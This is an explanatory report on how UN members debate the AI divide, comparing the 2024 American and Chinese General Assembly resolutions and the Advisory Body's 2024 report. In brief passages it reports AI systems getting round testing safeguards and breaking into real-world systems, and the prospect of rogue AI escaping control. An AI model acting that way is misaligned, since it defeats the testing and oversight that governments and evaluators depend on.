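# The AI divide in United Nations debates on AI governance

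## What the AI divide means and how the United Nations decides

The AI divide is the gap between and within countries in the capacity to develop, use, adapt and govern artificial intelligence. Since 2024, United Nations members have treated it as a central problem in most of their agreements on AI. They agree much less on how important it is compared with the harm AI systems themselves might cause, and therefore on what the UN should do first.

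Both views came up in New York within days of each other in September 2026. On 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission called for limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, in a joint appeal titled *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wanted mandatory tests before release, independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and perhaps a new international institution to set standards and help verify them. Two days later, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the UN Security Council that developing countries cannot be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", nor simply receive rules that they had little part in writing, as Reuters reported in *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*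 (Dunya News, 2026). The Group of 77 (2026), the main bloc of developing countries, had already declared at a UN meeting in Geneva that July that AI is, for its members, "first and foremost, a development issue".

### Three layers of the divide

The AI divide has three layers. The outermost is access to products, such as a chatbot that people can open or software that a hospital can buy to read scans. The second is the capacity to train new models or adapt existing ones to local languages and needs, which takes engineers, chips, data and electricity. The third is the capacity to govern, which takes institutions that can write rules for AI, test systems against them and reject those that fail. The Group of 77 drew much the same distinction in Geneva when it predicted that the next AI divide would be less about access to technology than about the capacity to shape it.

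A country can have access to AI without being able to adapt or evaluate it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* (2026), described AI reading a mother's scan at a rural clinic in minutes, early enough to catch a cancer. Suppose that the clinic rents this service from a foreign company, that nobody in the country can retrain the software on local patients, and that the health ministry employs no one able to measure how many tumours it misses. The patient still benefits, but the country can do little if the company withdraws the service. It also may not notice if the software works less well on local patients than on the population it was designed for, and could do little about it. The South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, made a similar point in its *Statement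 to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), arguing that access without the capability to use AI "does not amount to inclusion". It warned of dependence on outside systems, including some that foreign developers have trained on developing countries' own data.

The layers matter in negotiation because each requires a different kind of help. Cheap subscriptions widen access but do not help the health ministry, and a training course for regulators does not provide the country with chips. A donor can therefore offer one of these and truthfully say that it is helping to close the AI divide, while leaving most of the divide in place.

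### From "digital divide" to "AI divide"

The phrase "AI divide" extends an older one, "digital divide", which was already in use in the 1990s. The older phrase became standard UN language at the World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Governments there committed to turning the digital divide into a "digital opportunity", and in Tunis they welcomed a voluntary fund for that purpose. Much of the argument was about who had telephone lines, computers and internet service, and who would pay to extend them.

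In January 2026 the Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries, still treated AI as one digital divide among several. Its statement to consultations that month referred to "artificial intelligence and other digital divides" and traced them to missing infrastructure, connectivity and skills. By July Guterres was treating the AI divide as a later and worse stage of the same condition, warning that the digital divide must not "harden" into it. The Group of 77 meanwhile added computing capacity, data, energy, research and institutions to its list of shortages. The older term probably made the new one easier to adopt, because diplomats had spent two decades negotiating over finance and technology transfer under the heading of the digital divide and could apply those demands to AI with little redrafting.

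### The equity framing and the safety framing

The requests of September 2026 reflect two ways of describing AI as a subject for the UN. They differ in the problem they start from, the remedy, and who has to act.

The equity framing treats unequal capacity as the main problem and redistribution as the main remedy. The Group of 77 set out this view in full in its statement of 8 May 2026. It said that a small number of countries and corporations, "mainly from the North", control the data, infrastructure and computing power, and that the rest risk remaining consumers. The Group asked for technology transfer on fair terms, predictable finance, and affordable access to data, computing resources and models. It also wanted governments to examine "measures that restrict technology flows", which could include export controls, the national rules that limit sales of advanced chips abroad. Under this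 framing, the duty to act falls on those who hold the capacity, chiefly rich states and the companies based in them.

The safety framing is concerned with harm caused by AI systems, whoever owns them, and its remedies are tests, safeguards and limits. The signatories of the Finnish president's appeal cited recent cases in which AI systems had got round testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. They first asked companies for safety protocols and outside evaluation, then asked governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents, and finally asked the UN's members to explore the new institution. In this framing a developing country is one more place where harm might occur, whereas in the equity framing it is owed something.

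Few governments hold only one of these views. In the same May statement, the Group of 77 complained of algorithmic bias and surveillance and said that voluntary approaches alone "are insufficient to address systemic risks". The leaders who called for control of frontier AI wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap" between countries. They also wanted every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

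A practical reason for this is that both tasks need the same people. A ministry without technical staff can neither adapt a model for its clinics nor tell whether the model is dangerous. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Thibault Camelli and Joris de Mooij, 2026) says that many states have no infrastructure for safety testing. The South Centre listed the ability to "test, evaluate and verify" AI systems as a missing capacity, alongside electricity and computing power, and said it was needed for development. Some rich states also link development and safety. French President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that every region should have its own computing power and the means to audit the models it uses (China Daily, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Money for a national testing laboratory serves both aims.

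The AI divide and AI safety framings no longer overlap when a safeguard works by keeping something scarce. A government short of computing capacity sees a large cluster of advanced chips as something it lacks, while someone worried about frontier AI sees the same cluster in another country as one more place where things can go wrong. Open models raise a similar difficulty. The South Centre wants the UN to promote open-source AI so that countries can adapt it and avoid depending on a single supplier, while a critic concerned with misuse will answer that no developer can recall a model once others have copied it. On such questions the two framings support opposite policies, and a government has to choose. For the Geneva meeting, the UN proposed "Bridging AI divides" and "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" as separate thematic clusters.

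### What a General Assembly resolution can do

UN members have done most of their work on AI in the General Assembly. According to the Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025), all 193 members have a vote there and none has a veto. But the Assembly can require very little of them. Under Article 10 of the UN Charter, it may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations. It cannot order a government to test a model, pay for a data centre or sell a chip. Its binding decisions concern the UN's own affairs, which the Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly* lists as the regular budget, elections to certain UN bodies, and the admission and suspension of members.

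The Assembly can also create institutions. In August 2025 it set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva. Members could have used their budget power to support the Dialogue, but chose not to. Camelli and de Mooij report that the Dialogue received no new money from the regular budget and had to rely on voluntary contributions and existing staff. Members also designed it for discussion rather than treaty negotiation.

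A resolution begins when a government writes a draft and becomes its main sponsor. The government usually negotiates informally with other delegations before it formally submits, or "tables", the draft. Others can sign on as co-sponsors until the resolution is adopted. According to the United Nations' *Action Phase*, a guide for students who simulate UN meetings, the sponsors "own" the draft. Other delegations may press for changes, but the sponsors decide which revisions to accept, unless the whole body later amends the text. Co-sponsoring signals strong support, so a long list of co-sponsors is better evidence of enthusiasm than adoption is. Drafters also reuse old resolutions, often with few changes from year to year, so a phrase such as "AI divide" is easy to repeat and awkward to remove once it is in an agreed text.

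Most resolutions then pass by consensus, which means only that no state asked for a vote. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, from the same student guide, puts the share at roughly 80 percent. The American and Chinese resolutions on AI of 2024 both passed this way. Consensus is weaker than unanimity, because a state may dislike several paragraphs, let the resolution through, and explain its reservations afterwards. The argument for consensus is that no state has to obey the Assembly's resolutions, and a state that loses a vote is less likely to do what the majority recommends.

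The preference for consensus gives each delegation something close to a veto, because one formal objection is enough to break consensus. Sponsors therefore concede wording to keep reluctant states from objecting. A holdout can push only so far, because if the other states lose patience they can call a vote, win it, and restore whatever they had conceded. Otherwise, the final wording is usually close to what the most reluctant important state will accept.

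When a member asks for a recorded vote, the UN publishes each state's choice, which gives evidence about individual states that consensus cannot. On most subjects, a simple majority of the yes and no votes is enough, and abstentions do not count. Questions of peace and security, the budget and membership need a two-thirds majority. Delegations sometimes force a vote they know they will lose, to show how strongly they feel, and a majority sometimes wants a vote to show how isolated an opponent is.

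### The Group of 77 and China

Seventy-seven developing countries founded the Group of 77 in 1964, and it now has over 130 members. China works closely with the Group but does not count itself as a full member, which is why the name "the Group of 77 and China" is used. The Group usually presents one agreed statement on AI, as it does on trade or climate, and in Geneva the delegation of Uruguay read it out on the Group's behalf.

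Acting together gives the Group more than 130 of 193 votes, enough to pass any resolution, including one that needs two thirds. But winning a vote would do little about the AI divide, because the outvoted minority would include many of the states with the money and the chips, and the Assembly cannot make them hand over either. Unity mostly gives the Group more influence in the negotiations before a resolution is adopted. It also saves labour, because small missions cannot send a specialist to every consultation. Some governments struggle to send anyone at all, and in its statement of 8 April 2026 the Group of 77 requested travel support so that delegates from developing countries could attend the Dialogue.

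However, a common statement reveals little about any single member. The Group never votes internally, so its positions contain what no member blocked. China, whose companies build some of the world's strongest AI models, shares those positions with countries that have unreliable electricity. Vague wording makes this possible. The passage from May about restrictions on technology names no country or product, so a government targeted by American chip controls can support it alongside one that buys American chips freely.

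Five of the Group's members signed the September appeal: Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. They asked for mandatory testing before release and for states to explore an international institution for frontier AI. The Group had requested neither in its May or July statements. Those statements are good evidence of what over 130 governments will ask for jointly, but a poor guide to the most that an individual member such as Kenya would accept.

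### The Security Council and the non-military limit

The Security Council is the only UN body whose resolutions can bind all members. It has 15 seats, and any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a substantive decision. Its mandate is international peace and security, so a government that wants it to take up AI must first show that AI falls within that mandate. France made that case on 23 September 2026, at the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. The American representative replied that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global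 governance". Since the United States has a veto, its opposition alone makes a binding resolution on frontier AI unlikely for now.

Developing states hold a large majority in the General Assembly and can keep the AI divide near the top of its agenda, but the Assembly can only make recommendations. The Security Council could in principle impose limits on AI, but most developing states have no seat on it in any given year.

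Military AI complicates the division of labour further. The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024, and the one that created the scientific panel and the Dialogue, apply only to the "non-military domain". The UN has long dealt with weapons separately, including in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, and in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI that the First Committee had sent it. Governments did not want to reopen those negotiations in a text about development. The exclusion probably also made agreement easier, because the leading military powers could support the resolutions without accepting any constraint on their armed forces. But the exclusion does not match the technology very well. In *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*,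 the United Nations' record of a Security Council debate in September 2025, speakers treated AI's promise for development and its use as a weapon as two edges of the same sword. Guterres said in Geneva that the Dialogue is about civilian AI, yet the "same models and chips have moved onto the battlefield".

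## The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on artificial intelligence, 78/265, on 21 March 2024 and its second, 78/311, on 1 July. The United States led the work on the first, and China on the second. Both passed without a vote, and neither is binding. The Assembly's decisions in both texts begin with the same commitment "to bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries". The American text then deals at length with the safety of AI systems, which the Chinese text hardly addresses, although its drafters reused a good deal of the American wording.

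### Two negotiations

Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the Associated Press that the American government went to the General Assembly "to have a truly global conversation" about managing AI. Lederer (2024), in *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts to ensure artificial intelligence is...*, reported that American diplomats negotiated for several months with more than 120 countries, including Russia, China and Cuba. The resulting draft, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is dated 11 March and lists 55 sponsors. The General Assembly's own record gives 21 March as the date of adoption, though AGORA's *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, mistakenly gives 11 March.

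On 14 March the United States and 54 co-sponsors urged the remaining UN members to sign on to their proposed resolution. The European Union's diplomatic service published their appeal as *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (EEAS, 2024). It was almost entirely about benefits. The sponsors wrote about poverty, health, food, climate, energy and education, promised to close AI divides through capacity-building, and never used the word "risk". They evidently thought that development would win over a membership made up mostly of developing countries. The resolution had just over 60 co-sponsors that day and 123 a week later.

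Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador, discussed harm more when she introduced the draft. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* records her warning that AI-generated content could damage political debate in a year when more than half the world's population would vote. She also said that no government should be able to use AI to undermine peace and human rights.

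China had already set out its own position in October 2023, when President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing. China held that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system, and that AI suppliers must respect the sovereignty of the countries they serve. It opposed exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" (a UN term for sanctions imposed outside the Security Council) that obstruct other countries' AI. On safety, China supported testing AI systems and grading them by risk, and wanted them to stay under human control. It also backed UN talks on a new international institution to govern AI.

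Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, said that his government proposed the 2024 resolution because the AI gap between the developed North and the developing South was widening (Lederer, 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*). In *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (China Daily, 2024), the state news agency Xinhua counted four rounds of consultations with other members. China tabled the draft on 25 June, and the Assembly adopted it six days later with its paragraphs unchanged. China's representative is the only speaker on the draft in the United Nations' meeting summary, *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide*. He argued that developing countries had not been able to benefit fully from AI and that poverty remained the greatest global challenge.

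Much of the 2023 initiative is missing from the adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which contains nothing explicit on sovereignty, exclusive groups or coercive measures. China probably dropped these, or never proposed them, to gain Western states' support. That would not explain why the text also omits graded testing and human control, since Western states had sponsored similar measures in March. The simpler explanation is that China wanted a text about capacity and little else. Fu drew a similar distinction, calling the American resolution "more general" and his own a text on "capacity building".

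### Clause by clause

| Subject | Resolution 78/265, led by the United States | Resolution 78/311, led by China |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI in support of the UN's development goals | Increase international help for AI capacity in developing countries |
| Scope | Civilian AI, from pre-design to decommissioning | The same, with a more explicit exclusion of military use |
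| Human rights | A paragraph of its own, with a call to stop using certain systems | General statements that states must respect rights, and a call to counter algorithmic bias |
| Safeguards and testing | A long list of encouraged measures, including tests before deployment | A general aim of minimising risk |
| AI divide | Existing divides that states should close | Divides that "continue to widen" |
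| Technology transfer | On mutually agreed terms | On mutually agreed terms |
| Financing | A call to mobilise it urgently, with no sum | Encouragement to increase it, with no sum |
| Sovereignty | No mention by name; states keep their "distinct national" approaches to regulation | No mention by name; help should follow recipients' own policies |
| Business conditions | One aim of cooperation between governments and companies | A separate call to the international community |

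Neither resolution defines artificial intelligence, but the American drafters defined "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems. China's drafters copied most of that definition word for word ("human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive", and respectful of human rights and international law) but left out "privacy preserving", and the word "privacy" appears nowhere in their text. In the American text, the Assembly also recalled its 2022 resolution on the right to privacy and asked several times for personal data to be protected.

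The July resolution also covers harm in less detail. In March the Assembly recognised that improper or malicious AI poses risks, and it named discrimination, damage to the integrity of information, accidents and threats from malicious actors. In July it kept the opening of that passage and said that such AI "could pose potential risks and challenges", but left out the list.

The sixth paragraph of the American resolution is its longest, with seventeen items, many of them on safeguards. The Assembly encouraged states to find, test and reduce risks before AI systems go into use, and to let users and outsiders report flaws and incidents afterwards. It also favoured labels or watermarks on AI-generated content where these are technically feasible, and human review or redress for people harmed by automated decisions. The list covers much of what a national AI regulator would do. But the paragraph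 only "encourages" these steps, "where appropriate" and in line with each state's priorities. It sets no threshold above which a model needs stricter tests and names no outside body to check the results. "Advanced" AI appears once, in an item on sharing information.

China's drafters used almost none of this. Their text mentions "testing" only as a stage in the life of an AI system. *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation* (Correa, 2024) says the July resolution calls for "robust frameworks" against misuse, including cyberattacks, but the resolution contains no such call. Correa directs the South Centre, and the reading may reflect what its members want.

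On paper, the American resolution is at least as generous with assistance as the Chinese one. The American text, adopted in March, calls upon states to help developing countries in seven ways, including "urgently mobilizing" technology transfer, technical assistance and financing, and enabling developing countries to "harness data and compute resources". The Chinese text, adopted in July, mostly encourages such help, "in particular" from developed countries, and "encourages" is weaker than "calls upon" in UN drafting. Although it is about building AI capacity, the Chinese text does not mention computing power. It goes into more detail on training courses, joint research laboratories, capacity-building centres and national AI strategies. China could provide these itself, whereas American export controls had left it short of advanced chips.

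Both texts promise technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner has to consent, and a company that refuses to license a model or a chip design violates neither resolution. Neither text names a sum of money, sets a deadline or creates a fund. The Chinese text does provide for follow-up. In it, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report, "within existing resources", on the challenges developing countries face in building AI capacity. The report was due during the Assembly's eightieth session, which began in September 2025.

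China's other additions mostly change the emphasis. The Assembly declared that states should enjoy "equal opportunities" in designing, developing and using AI, which goes further than fair access to products. It noted the benefits of open-source software, open models and open data "as well as the potential risks", whereas in March it had mentioned open-source AI only as a subject for research. The principle that help should fit developing countries' "needs, policies and priorities" appears four times in the Chinese text and once in the American one. It protects policy space, the UN's term for a state's freedom to choose its own laws and development strategy, without using the word sovereignty. A donor that made computing credits conditional on a particular data law would be acting against this principle.

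Fu also said that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance. The Assembly instead endorsed a central and coordinating UN role in "international development cooperation", a much older and less contested position.

### The call to stop using certain systems

One sentence in the fifth paragraph of the American resolution comes closer to restricting AI than anything else in either text. It calls on all states, and on other stakeholders "where applicable", to "refrain from or cease the use of" two kinds of AI system: those that nobody could run without breaking international human rights law, which the text calls "impossible to operate" lawfully, and those that create "undue risks" for people's rights, above all the rights of vulnerable people. UN News (2024) featured the sentence prominently in its report on the resolution's adoption without a vote. Civil society groups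 praised it in ARTICLE 19's *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*, and thought it important that the call extended beyond governments.

It is hard for a system to qualify as the first kind. If a welfare ministry's software wrongly accuses disabled claimants of fraud, the ministry could correct the software or have an official check each accusation. The software can therefore be operated lawfully and does not meet the "impossible" test. A system that a government built to track members of a religious minority wherever they go is much more likely to qualify. The welfare software might still pose "undue risks", but the Assembly did not define "undue", and the word implies that some risk to human rights is acceptable. The government that runs the system also decides whether the risk is undue.

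Eight days earlier, the European Parliament had approved the EU's AI Act, which prohibits specific practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and punishes violations with fines. The Assembly chose not to list prohibited practices. Such a list would have been much harder to pass by consensus, because governments that use mass surveillance would have seen their own practices on it.

The sentence also covers only the use of AI systems. It calls on a ministry to switch off an abusive system, but does not directly call on the foreign company that built the system to stop selling it. In states that import most of their AI, the heavier duty therefore falls on the buyer. The first part of the paragraph goes slightly further, because it requires respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems, which the resolution defines to include development and sale. The sentence is even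 less relevant to frontier AI, because its test is whether a system violates rights, and a very capable model could pass that test even if its developer had no reliable way to control it.

China's drafters left out the sentence and kept only the general statement that states must respect human rights and fundamental freedoms. But China had co-sponsored the March resolution, which contained the sentence, and the Assembly reaffirmed that whole resolution by name in July, so the call still stands. The omission is weak evidence that China opposed the call, because the July text was about capacity-building and also left out much other material on safeguards.

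Brazil, Kenya, South Africa and other developing states put their names to the sentence at the start. This shows only that they did not regard a request to give up some uses of AI as incompatible with development. The request would have been easy to accept, because it left the judgement to them and came in the same resolution as the promises of finance and technology.

### The "business environment" and American export controls

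The sixth paragraph of the Chinese text asks governments and others to offer and encourage a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. In context, this mild wording can be read as criticism of American export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, on national security grounds, and it tightened the rules a year later. China regards such rules as discriminatory because they treat buyers differently according to nationality. On that view, a non-discriminatory business environment would let a Chinese company buy the same chips as an American one.

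Fu nearly confirmed this reading on the day of adoption, when he criticised a different measure, a rule that the US Treasury had proposed on 21 June to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He called it a sanction, asked the United States to lift it and, according to Lederer, said that it would "divide the world in terms of the standards". Such American actions did not foster an inclusive business environment, in China's view. It is a small inference that the phrase also applies to export controls, since the chip rules and the investment rule target the same Chinese industries and rest on the same security argument.

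Chinese official media also gave the phrase more prominence than its use in a single paragraph would suggest. Zhang (2024), in *UNGA adopts proposal by China on AI*, put it in the opening sentence of China Daily's report, and the Chinese government's Belt and Road Portal listed it among the resolution's main aims.

But the phrase came from the American text. In March the Assembly had recognised the need for governments, companies and researchers to collaborate on, among other things, a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". The surrounding sentences are about competitive markets and opportunities for small businesses, so an American official could read the phrase as ordinary competition policy. China gave it a paragraph of its own and addressed it to the whole international community. The United States could hardly object to words it had sponsored three months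 before. China cannot have devised the phrase as a reply to the Treasury's rule, which did not yet exist in March, but it took part in negotiating the American text and may have asked for the phrase then.

A second passage probably has a similar purpose. In the preamble, the Assembly noted "with concern" that actions inconsistent with international law and the UN Charter could hinder AI development. Critics of American sanctions have long used very similar language at the UN, and Cuba, Iran, Syria and Venezuela were among the draft's first sponsors. The United States could accept the passage because it regards its sanctions and export controls as lawful.

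Developing states also had a direct interest, because the 2023 American rules required licences to export advanced chips to several dozen countries besides China, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. For a government not subject to such restrictions, the same phrase could be a complaint about prices or dependence on a few suppliers. Correa called the combination of this phrase and the passage on open models "crucial", because open models can help developing countries build capacity. A state could therefore support the paragraph without taking China's side on chips.

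### Who sponsored which text

The United States and China each co-sponsored the other's resolution. Lederer reports that China was among the 123 co-sponsors of the American text, and the UN General Assembly's final list of sponsors for the Chinese text includes the United States. That list has more than 140 states, including China. Some accounts describe support for the Chinese text inaccurately. Correa wrote of "over 27 developing countries", which matches only the sponsors of the first draft, and Xinhua reported over 140 countries "saying yes", although the Assembly held no vote.

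The two groups of sponsors overlap heavily. The American resolution had 124 sponsors, including the United States, and the Chinese resolution had more than 140. Since the UN has only 193 members, more than 70 must have sponsored both. The number is almost certainly well above that minimum, which assumes that every member sponsored at least one of the resolutions.

The sponsor lists show more clearly where developing states stood. Twenty-one members of the Group of 77 were among the 55 initial sponsors of the American text. Eighteen of them also sponsored the Chinese one: Brazil, Cabo Verde, Chile, Côte d'Ivoire, Djibouti, the Dominican Republic, Equatorial Guinea, Jordan, Kenya, Liberia, the Maldives, Morocco, Peru, Sierra Leone, Singapore, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and Zambia. Eighteen is a minimum, because the count covers only early sponsors. The other three, Argentina, the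 Bahamas and Fiji, did not sponsor the Chinese text. Nor did India, although it had joined the American appeal of 14 March. India's poor relations with China are a likelier reason than the content of the resolution, which calls for much that India wants.

About 90 members of the Group of 77 other than China sponsored the July text. Their sponsorship is good evidence that its subject was popular with them, but not that they preferred it to the American text.

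The initial sponsors look more like two camps. The American draft's first sponsors included most of Western Europe, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada, and developing states from every region. The UN General Assembly's first version of the Chinese draft lists 28 sponsors, none of them Western. Only Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia appear on both lists. However, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Japan had all joined as sponsors of the Chinese draft within six days of the date on it.

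### Whether the texts were rivals

The two resolutions were arguably rivals. The American one already had a full paragraph on helping developing countries, and if China had cared only about building capacity, it could have built on that text through existing UN agencies. Instead, it spent four rounds of consultations on a text that covers much of the same ground, and so became the main sponsor of an AI resolution. Xinhua presented the result as proof of China's "pivotal role" in international AI cooperation. The United States had also sought support from developing countries. After its resolution was adopted in March, the ambassadors of the Bahamas, Morocco and Singapore joined the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, at her news conference, along with those of Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, used his own press conference to attack American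 policy.

Fu called the two texts complementary and thanked the United States for its "positive role", and the wording of the texts supports his description. The Chinese text reaffirms the American one and takes from it the opening commitment, most of the definition of trustworthy AI and the terms for technology transfer. No paragraph in either text contradicts a paragraph in the other. A government could follow both by testing AI systems before deploying them, as the American text recommends, and using the training that the Chinese text encourages to prepare people to run the tests.

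On balance, the word "rival" describes the sponsors better than the texts. The United States and China competed to be seen leading and disagreed about chips and investment, but they found wording on AI capacity that both could accept. Most developing states did not have to choose between the two powers, since they could support both texts without losing anything. The competition also gave each power a reason to make developing states further offers, as both later did. The agreement depended, too, on the American government wanting the UN to discuss AI governance, and by 2026 it no longer did.

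The two resolutions differ most in the language they offer later drafters. Both contain agreed language on the AI divide, finance and technology transfer, and each had more than 120 sponsors. Only the American resolution covers testing before deployment and includes a request to stop using dangerous systems.

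## The High-level Advisory Body's report of September 2024

In October 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres appointed 39 experts to his High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. They worked out what the UN should build to govern AI while governments negotiated the two resolutions. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), came out on 19 September, three days before UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. The experts made seven recommendations, none of which would forbid anyone to build or use an AI system. Much of the case for them is that most countries have little say in AI governance and little AI capacity.

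### The members and their consultations

The members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society groups in 33 countries and served as individuals. Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, chaired the group. Other members included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI; Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist known for exposing racist and sexist material in the data that companies use to train models; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had spent years funding research on the risk that AI could wipe out humanity. Because their views varied so much, the members called their text a "majority consensus", and none of them had to endorse every point.

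Guterres chose the body's members from government nominations and a public call for candidates. The United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* reports over 2,000 nominations. The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*, a set of slides from its secretariat, reports more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries. Both figures can be right if some people received several nominations.

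The group held 18 "deep dives" with more than 500 experts on subjects such as children, agriculture and open-source AI, and received over 250 written submissions. The United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024) reports more than 2,000 participants from every region. But an annex to the final report lists 47 consultation events in 2024, 15 of them in Europe and two in Africa. One of the 15 was a dialogue between the African Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

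### What changed after the interim report

The group published a first version of its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (UN AI Advisory Body, 2023), on 21 December 2023. The law professor David Kaye (2024) noted in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* that this was only two months after the group's formation. The experts deliberately proposed no institutions at that stage. They set out five principles, such as governing AI in the public interest and in line with human rights law, and seven functions that some international body or network should perform.

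The interim report also included a timetable, which showed what measures the experts were then willing to consider. Scientific assessment could begin within 6 to 12 months, as could a scheme to grade existing and upcoming models by risk, with "untenable" as the top grade. Capacity-building would take 12 to 24 months. Enforcement, verification and an emergency response capacity with "off-switches" would take more than 36 months. The Advisory Body wrote that nobody could rule out "rogue AI escaping control", and that the public interest required binding norms that states enforce.

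The United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023) invited comments until 31 March 2024, and the OECD (2024) was among those that responded. Some organisations wanted a new entity with "muscle and teeth". But the feedback on monitoring, verification and enforcement was that states would first have to accept treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for such functions. The experts accepted this, and in the final report they kept the seven functions as background and set no date for the harder ones.

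The final report was more cautious than the interim one about enforcing safety, but more specific about equity and capacity. In December the experts had only mentioned models for sharing benefits, such as the vaccine alliance Gavi and the physics laboratory CERN. By September they had designed a fund and estimated its cost. They had also added a framework for training data, after respondents complained that the interim report neglected it.

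### Three gaps in AI governance

The UN AI Advisory Body identified three gaps in how the world governs AI. The coordination gap is that many bodies, including some within the UN, work on AI without a common plan. The Advisory Body counted 29 documents on AI from the UN and related organisations, none of them binding, and 27 older instruments that might apply to AI, 23 of them binding. The implementation gap is that promises do not lead to results, because nobody holds governments and companies to them and many countries lack the means to act. The representation gap is that most countries take no part in the main agreements.

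To measure representation, the experts took seven international initiatives from outside the UN and counted which countries had endorsed each one:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022 to 2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the declaration of the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety (2023)
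- the ministerial statement of the Seoul AI summit (2024)

The Advisory Body left out regional agreements, and it did not count a country as a participant merely because it belonged to the European Union or the African Union. Seven countries had joined all seven initiatives it examined, and 118 had joined none. The 118 were 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, 25 of 33 in the Latin American and Caribbean group, one of 23 in the Eastern European group and none of the 29 in the Western group.

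The figure of seven means little because the sample includes a G7 statement, so only the G7 countries could have joined everything. The figure of 118 is better evidence, since a single endorsement was enough to keep a country off the list of those that joined nothing. However, it measures signatures rather than influence, and some absent states may not have wanted to sign. The secretariat's slides show that nine of the 118 were among the top 60 countries in AI. The count also excludes UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and the two General Assembly resolutions, which were open to nearly every state.

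The UN AI Advisory Body considered excluding countries from AI governance ineffective as well as unfair. If only some countries adopt safety rules, companies and governments elsewhere can gain by having weaker ones. In a footnote, the body added that any future "red lines" for AI would be enforceable only with global support. On this argument, even a state that worries mainly about safety has a reason to include the 118 countries left out.

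The figures on computing power are more striking but rest on weaker data. According to the experts, no developing country hosts any of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models, and only one African country appears in the top 300. They relied on the TOP500 list of supercomputers and admitted that it is a rough proxy, since most of these machines lack the graphics processors that advanced AI needs. The list also misses many company data centres. China had machines in the top 20 in 2024, so the claim about developing countries holds only if China is not counted as one, or if its listed machines are not considered capable of training large AI models. There is little doubt that computing power is concentrated, however, since two countries account for half of the world's largest data centres.

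### The seven recommendations

The last column of this table is a judgement about the reasons the experts gave, since they did not sort their recommendations by equity and safety.

| Recommendation | Main tasks | Basis of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| International scientific panel on AI | Annual report on capabilities, opportunities and risks; quarterly digests on uses for development; extra reports on new risks | Both |
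| Policy dialogue on AI governance | Twice-yearly UN meetings to compare rules, discuss the panel's reports and share serious incidents voluntarily | Both |
| AI standards exchange | Register of definitions and of standards for evaluating AI; search for missing standards | Mainly safety |
| Capacity development network | Linked centres that offer training, computing power and data | Mainly equity |
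| Global fund for AI | Money for shared computing power, models, data sets and testing tools | Mainly equity |
| Global AI data framework | Principles for training data, standards on its origin, and ways to share it | Mainly equity |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support for the other six; advice to the Secretary-General | Both, indirectly |

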